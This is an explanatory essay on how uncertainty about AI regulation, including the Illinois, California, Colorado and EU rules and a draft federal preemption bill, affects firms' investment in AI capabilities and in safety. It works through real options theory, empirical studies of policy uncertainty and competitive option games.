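# How regulatory uncertainty affects investment in AI capabilities and AI safety

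## What is uncertain in AI rules and what firms are investing in

Regulatory uncertainty is doubt about whether a rule will come, what it will require, when it will apply, and whether officials will enforce it and legislators will keep it. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) face a good deal of it, because lawmakers in Washington, the American states, Brussels and London have not settled what to require of them. These companies are spending very large sums on more powerful systems. They are also spending money on making those systems safe, though nobody outside the companies can say with confidence how much. Much of the spending is irreversible, or sunk, meaning that the company cannot recover the money if plans change. Economists have long studied how regulatory uncertainty affects investment in power stations, medicines and banks. In AI, it may affect spending that makes a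 system stronger differently from spending that makes it safer.

### One developer's decision

On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a law on "frontier" models, those that take the most computing power to train. It goes further than earlier state laws by requiring large developers to hire outside auditors, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

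From 1 January 2028, such a developer must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. The plan must describe the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it assesses models against them, and how it responds to the results. Every year, an independent auditor must check whether the developer has complied.

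Suppose a developer is deciding in December 2026 whether to build a testing programme to that standard. It would have about thirteen months to hire evaluators, design tests, set aside computing time to run them, and start keeping records that an outsider could follow. But the audit duty may not exist by then, because two members of Congress have drafted a bill that could override the Illinois Act. The Act also lets state officials designate a federal law as equivalent if it too requires independent audits, and a developer may then comply with that law instead. So the developer does not know whether in 2028 it will answer to Illinois, a federal agency or neither.

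The fine cannot exceed $1 million for a first violation or $3 million for a later one, and $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just over the revenue threshold. A company that weighed only the fine might not build an expensive programme even if it were sure the law would survive. In practice, it would also weigh its customers, its reputation, the risk of lawsuits and the usefulness of the test results, most of which do not depend on what Illinois does.

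### Strictness and doubt

How strict a rule is and how uncertain it is are separate things. Suppose a rule would cost a developer $100 million to meet and has an even chance of surviving. Its expected cost is $50 million, so on average it is as strict as a rule that costs $50 million and is certain to apply. But under the uncertain rule, the developer doesn't know whether it will have to spend $100 million or nothing, and if it spends early, it may buy something it never needed.

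More generally, if a rule costs C and applies with probability p, the expected cost is pC and the spread around it (the standard deviation) is C√(p(1−p)). The spread is widest when p is one half. For the $100 million rule:

| Chance that the rule applies | Expected cost | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 million | $30 million |
| 50% | $50 million | $50 million |
| 90% | $90 million | $30 million |

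As a bill's chance of passing rises from near zero to 50%, its expected cost to firms and the uncertainty about whether it will pass both increase. Beyond 50%, the expected cost keeps rising but the uncertainty falls. If firms cut investment while a bill gains support, the cut alone therefore does not show whether they are reacting to the rule itself or to the uncertainty.

The doubt itself comes in four kinds, and AI law currently supplies an example of each.

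*Whether a rule will come.* Congress has been discussing a federal law on frontier models and has not passed one.

*What it will demand.* Colorado has a new law on automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, and its attorney general must write the detailed rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the final rules would arrive only shortly before the law took effect. The attorney general's office had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw objected that the offer is not binding, leaves the phrase undefined and gives businesses "nothing concrete to plan against". The Chamber is a business lobby that was asking for at least a year's delay, so it had reason to overstate the problem. But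 the statute supports its complaint about timing. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, developers' duties begin on 1 January 2027, the same day as the attorney general's deadline for adopting the rules.

Firms can be uncertain about when a rule will apply. The European Union's rules on high-risk AI were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 firms preparing for them learned that the date might be delayed by more than a year.

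Firms may not know whether a rule will be enforced or will last. Colorado's governor signed the state's first AI act in May 2024 with a start date of February 2026, which the state later moved to 30 June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). On 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Less than three weeks later, before the act had taken effect, the state repealed and replaced it. The old act required users of AI systems to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, while the new one deals mainly with notices, documentation and human review. A company that had prepared its compliance programme for the first act on time would have done some of that work for nothing.

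### The rules in December 2026

The United States has no general federal statute on AI, but in December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order to restrain state regulation of it. According to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), the order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws that are more than "minimally burdensome". It also told the Commerce Department to list problematic laws, and threatened to withhold broadband and other grants from states that have them. By mid-June 2026, the White House had given no indication that it had taken a state to court or withheld money under the order, and state legislators had introduced more AI bills than in the year before.

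An executive order directs federal officials and cannot by itself repeal a state statute. The privacy group EPIC has made this argument against every federal move since the order (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Courts could still strike down a state law, and Congress could override one, which lawyers call preemption. In July, an administration proposal singled out Colorado's first AI act (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026), which Colorado had repealed two months earlier.

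California, New York and Illinois now regulate frontier developers. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and requires developers to disclose their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Under a 2026 law, SB 813, California will also certify independent organisations to verify companies' safety claims, and on 18 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom issued an order asking state agencies to recommend further safety measures (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Tracker, a compliance website. Illinois requires developers to file a disclosure statement from the same day, and safety plans and audits are due a year later.

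The three laws are similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard. This reduces the uncertainty for the developer in the opening case, because California and New York would still require a published safety framework if a court struck down the Illinois law. Only Illinois requires the annual audit, however, so money spent on preparing for auditors is more likely to be wasted than money spent on the tests.

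Colorado's replacement law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cautioned in May that a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay it. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave that date in *A view from DC* and noted that California's regulations on automated decisions start the same day. These rules concern how businesses use AI on individuals. They have little to do with catastrophic risk, and they apply to far more companies than the frontier laws do.

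Congress could displace much of this. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens", while leaving states free to enforce general laws on fraud, consumers and children. The White House also argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is inherently interstate, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), DLA Piper interprets the language as broad enough to cover all three frontier laws.

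The draft combines preemption with federal requirements for frontier models, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state requirements. A testing programme built for Illinois might therefore keep a good part of its value under the draft, but would keep much less under a law that only banned state regulation. The draft never had a strong chance of passing. The Institute for Law & AI called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but said Congress should not pass it as written and expected opposition from both parties.

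Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, by 256 seats to 169 in the House and 55 to 44 in the Senate, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). The law firm expects AI to top the agenda when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Bills that the old Congress has not passed lapse at that point. New ones must get past a president who favours light regulation, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes. On WilmerHale's count, the Democrats would need 34 Republican votes in the House and at least 12 more votes in the Senate. The election has made a federal law more likely and has probably made its content harder to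 predict.

The European Union has a comprehensive statute, the AI Act, and the uncertainty has been mostly about when its duties apply. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans on certain practices have applied since 2 February 2025, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The original text set 2 August 2026 for most duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. Monitaur, a company that sells AI governance software, tells insurers to use the "16-month runway", which matches the delay from August 2026 to December 2027.

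Britain has no general AI statute. Existing regulators apply existing law in their own fields, an approach the Conservative government set out in a 2023 white paper. In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful models. It has not enacted any, so those developers still do not know whether such a law will come at all.

### What the money buys

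Capability investment is spending that makes AI systems more powerful or lets them serve more customers. It covers chips, data centres and the power to run them, as well as research, which includes researchers' pay, experiments and the training of new models. Safety investment is spending that lowers the chance or severity of harm. Some of it is general, such as research into why models deceive people or how to monitor them, and keeps its value whatever legislators do. The rest is rule-dependent, which means it benefits the firm mainly if a particular rule is enforced.

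The Illinois Act shows that the two sorts of safety spending can be closely linked. Testing whether a model can help make a weapon is useful to a developer under any law, at least because it can reveal the problem before customers find it. Few companies would prepare an audited account of that testing, send state officials a summary of internal risks every three months, or keep the full audit report for five years after a model's retirement unless they were required to.

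Figures for physical investment are good because listed companies report it. At the start of 2026, Amazon forecast about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet (Google's parent) $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion, which adds up to roughly half a trillion dollars. Not all of it is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses, and companies revise these forecasts every quarter. Adding OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on computing would count some machines twice, because they rent much of their computing from the big cloud companies.

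Data on AI safety investment are poor because the leading developers do not report it as a separate item in their accounts, and the available proxies are old or indirect. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated that about 2% of AI research articles from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety, but papers are an indirect measure of spending because companies do not publish all the research they pay for. The best-known figure for computing power comes from OpenAI's July 2023 pledge to give 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on the control of very capable AI. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team never received it, and OpenAI disbanded the team that same month. The new laws may not improve the data much. The Illinois Act lists in detail what a developer must publish and what an auditor must cover, but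 neither list includes a safety budget, a headcount or a share of computing power.

A company that wanted to report its safety spending honestly would still have to decide what to count, because some spending serves both safety and commercial aims. Strong security stops criminals from stealing a dangerous model and also protects the company's most valuable property. A model that reliably follows instructions is less likely to do harm and easier to sell. Suppose a developer with a $10 billion research budget spends $200 million on alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) and $800 million on security and reliability. Its safety share is 2% if only alignment research counts and 10% if security and reliability count too, and no fact about the company would settle which definition is right. A change in a specific activity, such as testing before release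 or hiring auditors, is therefore better evidence of how firms respond to uncertain rules than a change in the overall safety share.

### Two questions and five views

There are three views of how firms invest when they cannot tell which AI rules will apply. The first is that they delay any irreversible investment, in capabilities or safety, because waiting lets them learn more before they spend. The second is that they delay safety work but keep investing in capabilities, because a competitor may take the market if they wait. The third is that they spend on safety sooner when a rule is threatened, to prepare for it, influence it or prevent it.

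Some argue that governments should wait before committing to AI rules, because the technology is changing quickly and a bad rule is hard to remove. Others argue that governments should commit early, because firms will not make long-lived safety investments based on rules they do not expect to last.

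## The view that uncertain rules delay all irreversible investment

The first view is that uncertainty about the rules holds back investment more than the rules themselves do. Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026) made this case about AI in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, written for the Brookings Institution. They reviewed research on the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, and found it mixed. In one study of 61 countries, firms that depended heavily on EU markets lost an average of 8% of their profits after the law took effect. Small technology firms did worse, while big IT service providers showed no significant decline. Other researchers found benefits, such as more demand for privacy technology. Vinals Musquera and Brennen thought the evidence on uncertainty was much more consistent in showing that firms put off investing when they cannot predict the rules,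 and that small firms suffer most. They warned that President Trump's order against state AI laws could harm innovation by adding to the uncertainty.

Companies that want one federal standard in place of many state laws rely on the same argument. It supports settled rules, whether lenient or strict, since a strict federal law that everyone expected to last would remove just as much doubt. It gives only weak support to the three-year preemption in the draft bill that Obernolte and Trahan circulated in June, because a developer planning a data centre or testing programme that will run for ten years would still not know what rules to expect in the fourth year.

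### A worked example

Economists explain the delay with real options theory. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. It is similar to a financial option to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm that invests today gives up that right.

Suppose a project costs 100, which the firm cannot recover. In a year, legislators will settle a rule that is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. The project's value at the time the firm builds it is 150 if the rule is favourable and 70 if it is not. The interest rate is 10%.

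If the firm builds now, it pays 100 for a project worth 110 on average, a gain of 10. If it waits a year, it can choose to build only if the news is good. It then gains 50 half the time and loses nothing the other half, which is worth 0.5 × 50 / 1.1 = 22.7 today, so waiting is better by 12.7. Under the rule business schools usually teach, which is to invest whenever the expected value is above the cost, the firm would build now.

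Waiting remains the better choice unless the firm thinks a favourable rule is more than about 87% likely. If q is the chance of a favourable rule, building now yields 150q + 70(1 − q) − 100, or 80q − 30. Waiting yields 50q / 1.1, or about 45.5q. The two are equal when q is about 0.87. The project is profitable on average once q passes 37.5%, so between 37.5% and 87% the firm delays a project that it expects to make money. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, worked through a similar case, in which a factory costs $800 and the price of its product will either rise or fall by half. He found that the firm should wait if the chance of a rise is below 88%.

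Which legal outcome is good news depends on the project. A data centre that would earn less under a strict AI law benefits from a lenient one, while a testing programme designed for the Illinois auditors benefits if the Illinois law survives. The same uncertainty can therefore delay both projects, even though their investors hope for opposite outcomes. A strict law that everyone expected would instead discourage the data centre and encourage the testing programme.

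Uncertainty about a rule can leave the firm better off. Suppose legislators committed today to a compromise that made the project worth 110 for certain. The firm would build immediately and gain 10, but while the rule was undecided, its opportunity to build was worth 22.7. As Pindyck pointed out, uncertainty raises the value of a firm's opportunities while reducing how much it builds. When future oil prices became harder to predict in the mid-1980s, oil companies paid more than ever for offshore leases and spent less on developing them. So a company that asks for certainty may want certainty about a rule it likes. The delay may hurt outsiders most, such as the public that a testing programme would have protected.

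In the example, a government that wanted the firm to build now would have to offer a subsidy of more than 12.7 on a project costing 100, and withhold it from firms that waited. Pindyck concluded that stable and credible policy may do more for investment than tax incentives or lower interest rates.

### Why bad news matters more than good news

Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the US Federal Reserve, traced the delay to the possibility that a firm will come to regret investing. He made the argument in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983), and his 1980 working paper of the same title states it as a rule. A firm should invest now if the cost of delay exceeds the probability of regretting the investment multiplied by the size of the regret.

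In the worked example, a firm that invests now has a 50% chance of losing 30, because the project costs 100 and may be worth only 70. Waiting avoids this expected loss of 15. Delay costs the firm only about 2.3, because half the time it receives its gain of 50 a year late. The firm therefore gains about 12.7 by waiting.

The good outcome affects the decision only through the small cost of delay, and economists call this the bad news principle. For the firm to build now at even odds, the good outcome would have to rise from 150 to 430, making the project worth two and a half times its cost on average. Raising the bad outcome from 70 to just over 95 would have the same effect. A later analysis, *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, reaches a related result for competitive markets, where a change that affects only sufficiently high profits can leave the point at which firms invest unchanged.

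A government can encourage early spending on AI safety by limiting what firms lose if a rule changes. The Illinois Act's provision for equivalent federal laws already does some of this, because preparations for the Act's audits would keep their value under such a law. The principle also suggests that firms will delay keeping records for auditors much longer than they delay running tests, since only the records lose nearly all their value if the audit requirement is dropped.

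### How far the value must exceed the cost

The worked example has a single piece of news. Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel studied a firm that receives news continually, so that the value of its project moves up and down from day to day and the firm can invest whenever it likes. They asked how high the value has to be before the firm should stop waiting. The answer in McDonald and Siegel (1986), *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, is a threshold:

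V* = [b / (b − 1)] × I

b = ½ − (r − d)/s² + √( ((r − d)/s² − ½)² + 2r/s² )

Here I is the sunk cost of the investment, V* is the project value at which the firm should invest, and r is the risk-free interest rate. The volatility, s, is the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in the project's value. The yearly return the firm gives up by not owning the project is d, which for an apartment building would be the rent as a share of the building's value. The number b, which has no separate economic meaning, is above 1 whenever d is positive, and the closer it is to 1, the longer the firm should wait.

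If r and d are both 4% and volatility is 20%, then b is 2 and V* is 2I, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. At 40% volatility, b falls to about 1.37, and the project has to be worth about 3.7 times its cost. Pindyck considered volatility of 20% to 30% conservative for many projects. The table gives the threshold as a multiple of cost, with r at 4% throughout.

| Volatility (s) | d = 4% | d = 8% | d = 20% |
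|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.03 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 40% | 3.7 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

A firm that cared only about its average profit, and not about risk, would still use these multiples as its thresholds, because it waits to avoid a mistake it can foresee.

The profit lost by waiting, d (the columns), matters as much as uncertainty (the rows). When d is high, even a very uncertain project needs only a modest margin over its cost. Pindyck noted that d can include profits that competitors take by entering first, and this is the main reason to doubt that the theory applies equally to AI capabilities and AI safety. A new model may earn most of its revenue in its first year or two, before better ones replace it, which would put it towards the right of the table. Nobody has measured d for either kind of AI investment, so the formula can show whether each factor raises or lowers the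 investment threshold but cannot give a developer's actual threshold.

### Rules change in jumps

The formula assumes that a project's value drifts in small steps, as a share price does. But laws tend to stay the same for a long time and then change all at once, as when Colorado replaced its first AI act.

In their 1994 working paper, *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy*, Kevin Hassett and Gilbert Metcalf found that uncertainty about prices slows investment but uncertainty about taxes speeds it up. The published version, Hassett and Metcalf (1999), makes the slightly more cautious claim that firms can invest sooner as tax policy becomes less certain. For example, if a firm can claim a tax credit for 10% of a machine's price today but Congress may abolish the credit next year, the firm risks losing that money by waiting. It therefore has a reason to buy now, which grows stronger as repeal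 becomes more likely.

McDonald and Siegel's 1982 working paper contains a similar result for a project that might suddenly become worthless. Such a risk works like a higher interest rate. With r and d at 4% and volatility at 20%, a 10% yearly chance of collapse lowers the threshold from 2 to about 1.5 times the cost, because the opportunity may vanish while the firm waits. (This compares projects with the same value today. The risk of collapse also lowers the value itself, which makes the firm less likely to reach any threshold.)

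So whether uncertain policy delays investment depends on whether a firm that moves early secures today's terms. A buyer who claims a tax credit secures them, but a developer that builds a data centre or hires evaluators in 2026 mostly does not. The Illinois duties, for example, will apply to large developers from 2028 regardless of what they spent beforehand. Under such rules, a firm that invests early is exposed to the bad outcome, as in the worked example.

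In Nancy Stokey's *Wait and See* (2016), a firm knows that the tax on its profits will change once but does not know the new rate. It can save up both cash and projects, such as sites for new shops, and use them later. Stokey's 2013 working paper proves that if the firm knows the date of the change but not the new rate, it always stops investing for some period beforehand. After the change, it carries out the projects it has saved up, so investment booms, and the boom is larger if the new tax is low.

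In Stokey's numerical example, a firm stops investing entirely while it waits to learn its new tax rate. The rate is 20%, and in six months it will rise to either 22% or 42%, with roughly equal odds. During those six months, the firm's capital shrinks as equipment wears out. When the firm learns the new rate, its capital jumps almost to where it would have been if the firm had known the rate all along. If the firm had known from the beginning that the rate would be 42%, it would have invested less but would not have stopped, so the pause is a sign of uncertainty rather than of an expected tax.

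Bernanke had already described a pause in investment followed by a boom in an economy that imports energy. When foreign producers form a cartel, firms must choose between energy-intensive machines, which are best if the cartel collapses, and energy-saving machines, which are best if it lasts. Firms may leave their money idle while the cartel's future is unclear, even though either kind of machine is certain to earn something, because buying the wrong kind would be a lasting mistake. Once the cartel has survived long enough to look permanent, they spend the accumulated money on energy-saving machines all at once. An AI developer choosing whether to design its compliance programme for state auditors or a federal agency has the same reason to wait, even if either programme would be better than none.

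Both economists found that uncertainty delays investment only if it will end fairly soon. Bernanke observed that uncertainty unlikely to shrink soon does not affect the decision to invest, because the firm would learn nothing by waiting. In Stokey's model, a firm invests almost as normal when the change could come at any time and is unlikely in any given year. By this reasoning, Colorado's rules on automated decisions should have caused more delay in late 2026 than the prospect of a federal AI law, because the Colorado attorney general has a deadline of 1 January 2027 and Congress has none. The November election may have given firms more reason to wait for Congress by making a federal law more likely within a year or two.

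Stokey's result also depends on a firm's project still being available if the firm waits. If several firms could take the same project, they would race to be first instead of waiting. Stokey therefore expected the longest delays in industries where companies sell very different products. It is doubtful that AI developers building competing models can count on their projects remaining available, but rivals cannot take away a developer's opportunity to hire auditors for its own systems.

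### Evidence from newspapers and elections

Nobody has tested these models directly on AI firms. The broadest evidence on policy uncertainty comes from *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (2016), in which Baker, Bloom and Davis built an index largely from newspapers. They counted articles in ten American newspapers that mention uncertainty, the economy and a policy term such as "Congress" or "White House", and had people read 12,000 articles to check the method. The index rises around close presidential elections, wars and fights over the federal budget. When it is high, firms in sectors that depend on government policy, such as defence and healthcare, invest less and employ fewer people.

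Gulen and Ion (2016), in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, compared the index with the capital spending of American companies, using quarterly data on 10,278 firms from 1987 to 2013 (Szudejko, 2016, *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment (Digest Summary)*). When the index doubled, investment rates fell by about 8.7% on average, and the effect could last up to eight quarters. The index nearly tripled between 2007 and 2009, and Gulen and Ion estimated that this could explain about a third of the 32% fall in investment over that period. The effect was stronger in firms whose investments were harder to reverse, as real options theory predicts, and in firms that relied on government spending.

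Applying the 8.7% to an AI bill would be a mistake, because the index covers all economic policy and the average firm in the sample was not an AI company. But for a sense of scale, 8.7% of the capital spending that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta forecast for 2026 is about $43 billion. The ranges in Alphabet's and Meta's forecasts alone spanned a combined $30 billion. Even a response as large as the one Gulen and Ion estimated would be hard to distinguish from the companies' ordinary revisions to their plans.

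Other economists have studied elections, which make policy harder to predict at times known in advance. *Political Uncertainty and Corporate Investment Cycles* (Julio and Yook, 2012) examined national elections around the world and found that firms invested 4.8% less on average in election years than in other years. *Political Uncertainty and Investment* (Jens, 2017) found that firms' investment fell by 5% before elections for governor in American states, and by up to 15% among firms especially sensitive to politics. It also found that firms delayed issuing shares and debt to fund investments.

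Close elections should create the most doubt, but they are also more common in bad economic times, when firms would cut back anyway. Jens corrected for this by using term limits. A governor who has reached the limit cannot run again, which tends to make the race closer for a reason unrelated to the state's economy. With this correction, the estimated effect of a close election was more than twice as large as in a simple comparison.

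*Politically risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) reports on another study of governors' elections, by Nathan Falk and Cameron Shelton. They measured policy uncertainty by combining the closeness of each race with the distance between the state's two parties, since a close race between similar candidates creates little doubt about policy. A doubling of uncertainty reduced manufacturing investment in a typical state by about 2.5%. The investment did not return after the election, because firms had moved it to neighbouring states. In Louisiana, film tax credits became an issue in the 2015 governor's race, and Disney/ABC executives decided to film elsewhere. Jens, however, found that investment rebounded in some cases, depending on whether the incumbent won.

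The boom in Stokey's model therefore seems to depend on firms having nowhere else to invest. Falk and Shelton's result probably applies to data centres, because a company can choose between states until it starts building. It is less relevant to a national AI law, because moving investment to another country costs much more, and firms may have to wait for the outcome.

### Doubt, bad news and expected strictness

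A recession can make newspapers write more about uncertain policy and make firms invest less, without the uncertainty causing the cuts. Karolyi, in *A New Look at the Financial Consequences of Economic Policy Uncertainty*, an editorial in the journal that published Gulen and Ion's article, stressed that their result held after they controlled for many measures of general economic uncertainty. But those controls do not fully account for how weak the economy is.

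Akey, Julio and Liu (2023) tested this view in *Endogenous Policy Uncertainty*, using twelve text-based indices of policy uncertainty. For most of the indices, past economic conditions explained more than half of the variation over time. They then split each index into a part predictable from past wages, prices, employment, output and consumer sentiment, and an unpredictable part. Only the predictable part was associated with lower investment. The unpredictable part had no effect in most of their tests and occasionally a positive one. Julio is not hostile to the idea, since his work with Yook is among the best evidence that political uncertainty reduces investment.

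This is a serious problem for the newspaper studies because the unpredictable part still contained presidential elections and disputes over the federal debt ceiling, where one would most expect uncertainty to affect investment. Akey and colleagues noted that policy uncertainty may still matter, since the predictable part could contain real uncertainty that their method cannot separate from a weak economy. Gulen and Ion's 8.7% is best treated as a correlation that combines some effect of uncertainty with an unknown amount of bad news.

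The election studies provide better evidence, because recessions do not determine when elections are held and Jens's use of term limits removes much of the remaining problem. The national and state studies also cover many elections. Firms would have expected stricter policy from some and looser policy from others, so it is hard to attribute the average fall in investment to expected strictness. However, an election creates uncertainty about taxes, permits, wages and much else at once. The studies therefore show that firms delay investment when politics is unpredictable, but not how much a firm would delay because of uncertainty about a single AI rule.

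Expected strictness is a bigger problem for studies of a single policy. In *Certain Effects of Uncertain Taxes*, Hines and Keen (2018) observed that research on uncertain taxes rarely separates uncertainty from the expected level of tax. Baker and colleagues' tax measure, for example, adds up the value of tax provisions about to expire. When a large tax break nears its end, firms are less sure what they will pay, and they also expect to pay more. Hines and Keen showed in theory that if firms can adjust after learning the tax rate, a variable rate can increase their activity while raising the same revenue. Their model leaves out sunk costs, so it does not contradict the worked example, but it confirms that the argument depends on irreversibility.

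As with expiring tax breaks, the expected cost of an AI bill and the doubt about it rise together until the bill's chance of passing reaches 50%. Campello and Kankanhalli (2022), in *Corporate Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, suggest separating the two effects by looking at what firms sell as well as what they buy. A firm that expects worse business should invest less and get rid of more of its existing assets, while a firm that is merely unsure should do less of both, because selling an asset is also hard to reverse. If cloud companies delayed new data centres during a fight in Congress and also kept old ones they would normally have closed, doubt would be the better explanation.

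In their review, Campello and Kankanhalli report general agreement that uncertainty makes firms cut spending on fixed capital, but considerable disagreement about its effect on innovation. The first view is therefore less well supported for innovation, though Vinals Musquera and Brennen treat the evidence as equally strong for both. In Campello and Kankanhalli's own model, more uncertainty can increase research spending, because a firm can pay for research in stages and may lose the chance altogether if it waits.

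## The view that uncertain rules hold back safety but not capabilities

Waiting for the law to settle is useful only if the opportunity is still there afterwards. A developer that postpones a new model for a year may find that a competitor has released a similar one and signed up the customers. It loses little by postponing its preparations for an audit, because it can still make them later and few companies race to be first with an audited safety plan. Uncertainty about a single rule could therefore delay a company's safety work without affecting its investment in capabilities.

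Competition can also weaken safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review backed by many governments, warns that firms investing heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to firms that put speed first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) refers to recent models in which developers sacrifice safety to finish first. These pressures would exist even if the rules were settled, so the fact that a developer spends heavily on new AI models and little on safety is not, by itself, evidence that uncertain rules caused the gap.

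### Two projects with the same figures

The project in the last section cost 100 and would be worth 150 or 70, with equal odds, once legislators settled a rule in a year. Suppose a developer has two such projects. One is a new model, worth 150 under a lax rule and 70 under a strict one. The other is a testing and audit programme, with these values reversed. Without competitors, the developer would expect to gain 10 by starting either project now and 22.7 by waiting for the rule, so it would delay both.

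Let q be the chance that a rival takes the whole market for the new model during that year. Waiting to build the model is worth 22.7 × (1 − q), which falls below 10 once q passes 56%. Above that point the developer builds the model immediately but still puts off the audit programme. The table also gives the lowest chance of a favourable rule at which the developer would start without waiting.

| Chance of losing the project to a rival | Worth of waiting, at even odds | Lowest chance of a favourable rule for starting now |
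|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.7 | 87% |
| 25% | 17.0 | 65% |
| 56% | 10.0 | 50% |
| 90% | 2.3 | 40% |

The top row applies to the audit programme regardless of what happens to the model. If the developer thinks a strict rule is 60% likely and sees a 90% chance of losing the model's market if it waits, it will build the model even though the model does better under a lax rule. It will still delay the audit programme, even though the programme does better under a strict rule. An observer might wrongly conclude that the developer expected a lax rule.

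The developer's decision depends on how much of its gain a rival would take, as well as how likely the rival is to arrive. If a rival's arrival only halved the developer's gain, waiting would be worth about 11.4 even if the rival were certain to come, and the developer would delay the model too. The argument is therefore strongest in markets where the first firm keeps most of the customers. Companies that buy access to AI models can often switch suppliers, so a developer loses less by coming second.

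A fixed q is also a simplification. *Strategic investment under uncertainty*, a review of research on competing investors, notes that treating a rival's entry as a random loss favours earlier investment but does not explain why the rival enters. An AI developer's rivals face the same undecided rule, so they might also prefer to wait.

### When rivals can also wait

Economists study this problem with option games, models in which each firm decides when to invest based partly on what it expects the others to do. Grenadier (2002), in *Option Exercise Games*, found that competition "drastically erodes" the value of waiting. In his model, competing firms invest when a project's expected value is barely above its cost, instead of waiting for the large margins given by McDonald and Siegel's formula.

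In Grenadier's model, firms commit to an investment plan at the outset and do not react if a rival departs from its own. Back and Paulsen (2009), in *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games*, showed that a firm able to depart from the plan gains by investing sooner and taking the others' opportunities. In the competitive outcome they derived, waiting is worth nothing. Steg (2024), in *Strategic Irreversible Investment*, found that waiting can keep some of its value if each firm watches the other's capacity, because a firm that knows its rival will match any extra building has less reason to rush. With simpler strategies, the two firms compete until their investments only break even.

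Rivalry can even make firms wait longer to invest. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Helen Weeds, 2000) models two firms competing for one patent whose value rises and falls unpredictably. Each firm chooses when to pay for a research project, and the discovery then comes at a random time.

In one, each firm fears that the other will start first. With the last section's interest rate of 4% and volatility of 20%, and if research succeeds almost immediately, a firm with no rival would wait until the patent was worth twice the cost of the research, but with a rival, the first firm starts as soon as the patent is worth what the research costs.

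In the other pattern, both firms hold back longer than a single firm would, because whoever starts research first will set off a patent race. Weeds compared them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until somebody sprints for the finish. This pattern is more likely when the patent's value is very volatile or when research takes a long time to succeed, since a head start is then worth less.

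AI developers do not seem to be waiting for one another to invest, given how much the largest companies planned to spend in 2026. Mutual delay is more plausible for an expensive step that no developer has yet taken and that would pay off slowly. Weeds also warned that behaviour becomes more complicated with three or more firms, and AI has more than two leading developers.

Even the risk of disaster may not make it worthwhile for AI developers to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses an option game to analyze the race for artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human abilities. In its model, developers do not slow down when an accident would do more damage, because one that waits will either lose to a rival's successful system or suffer from a rival's failed one. The paper contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which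 developers can keep cooperating if the harm from an accident is greater than the advantage of being first.

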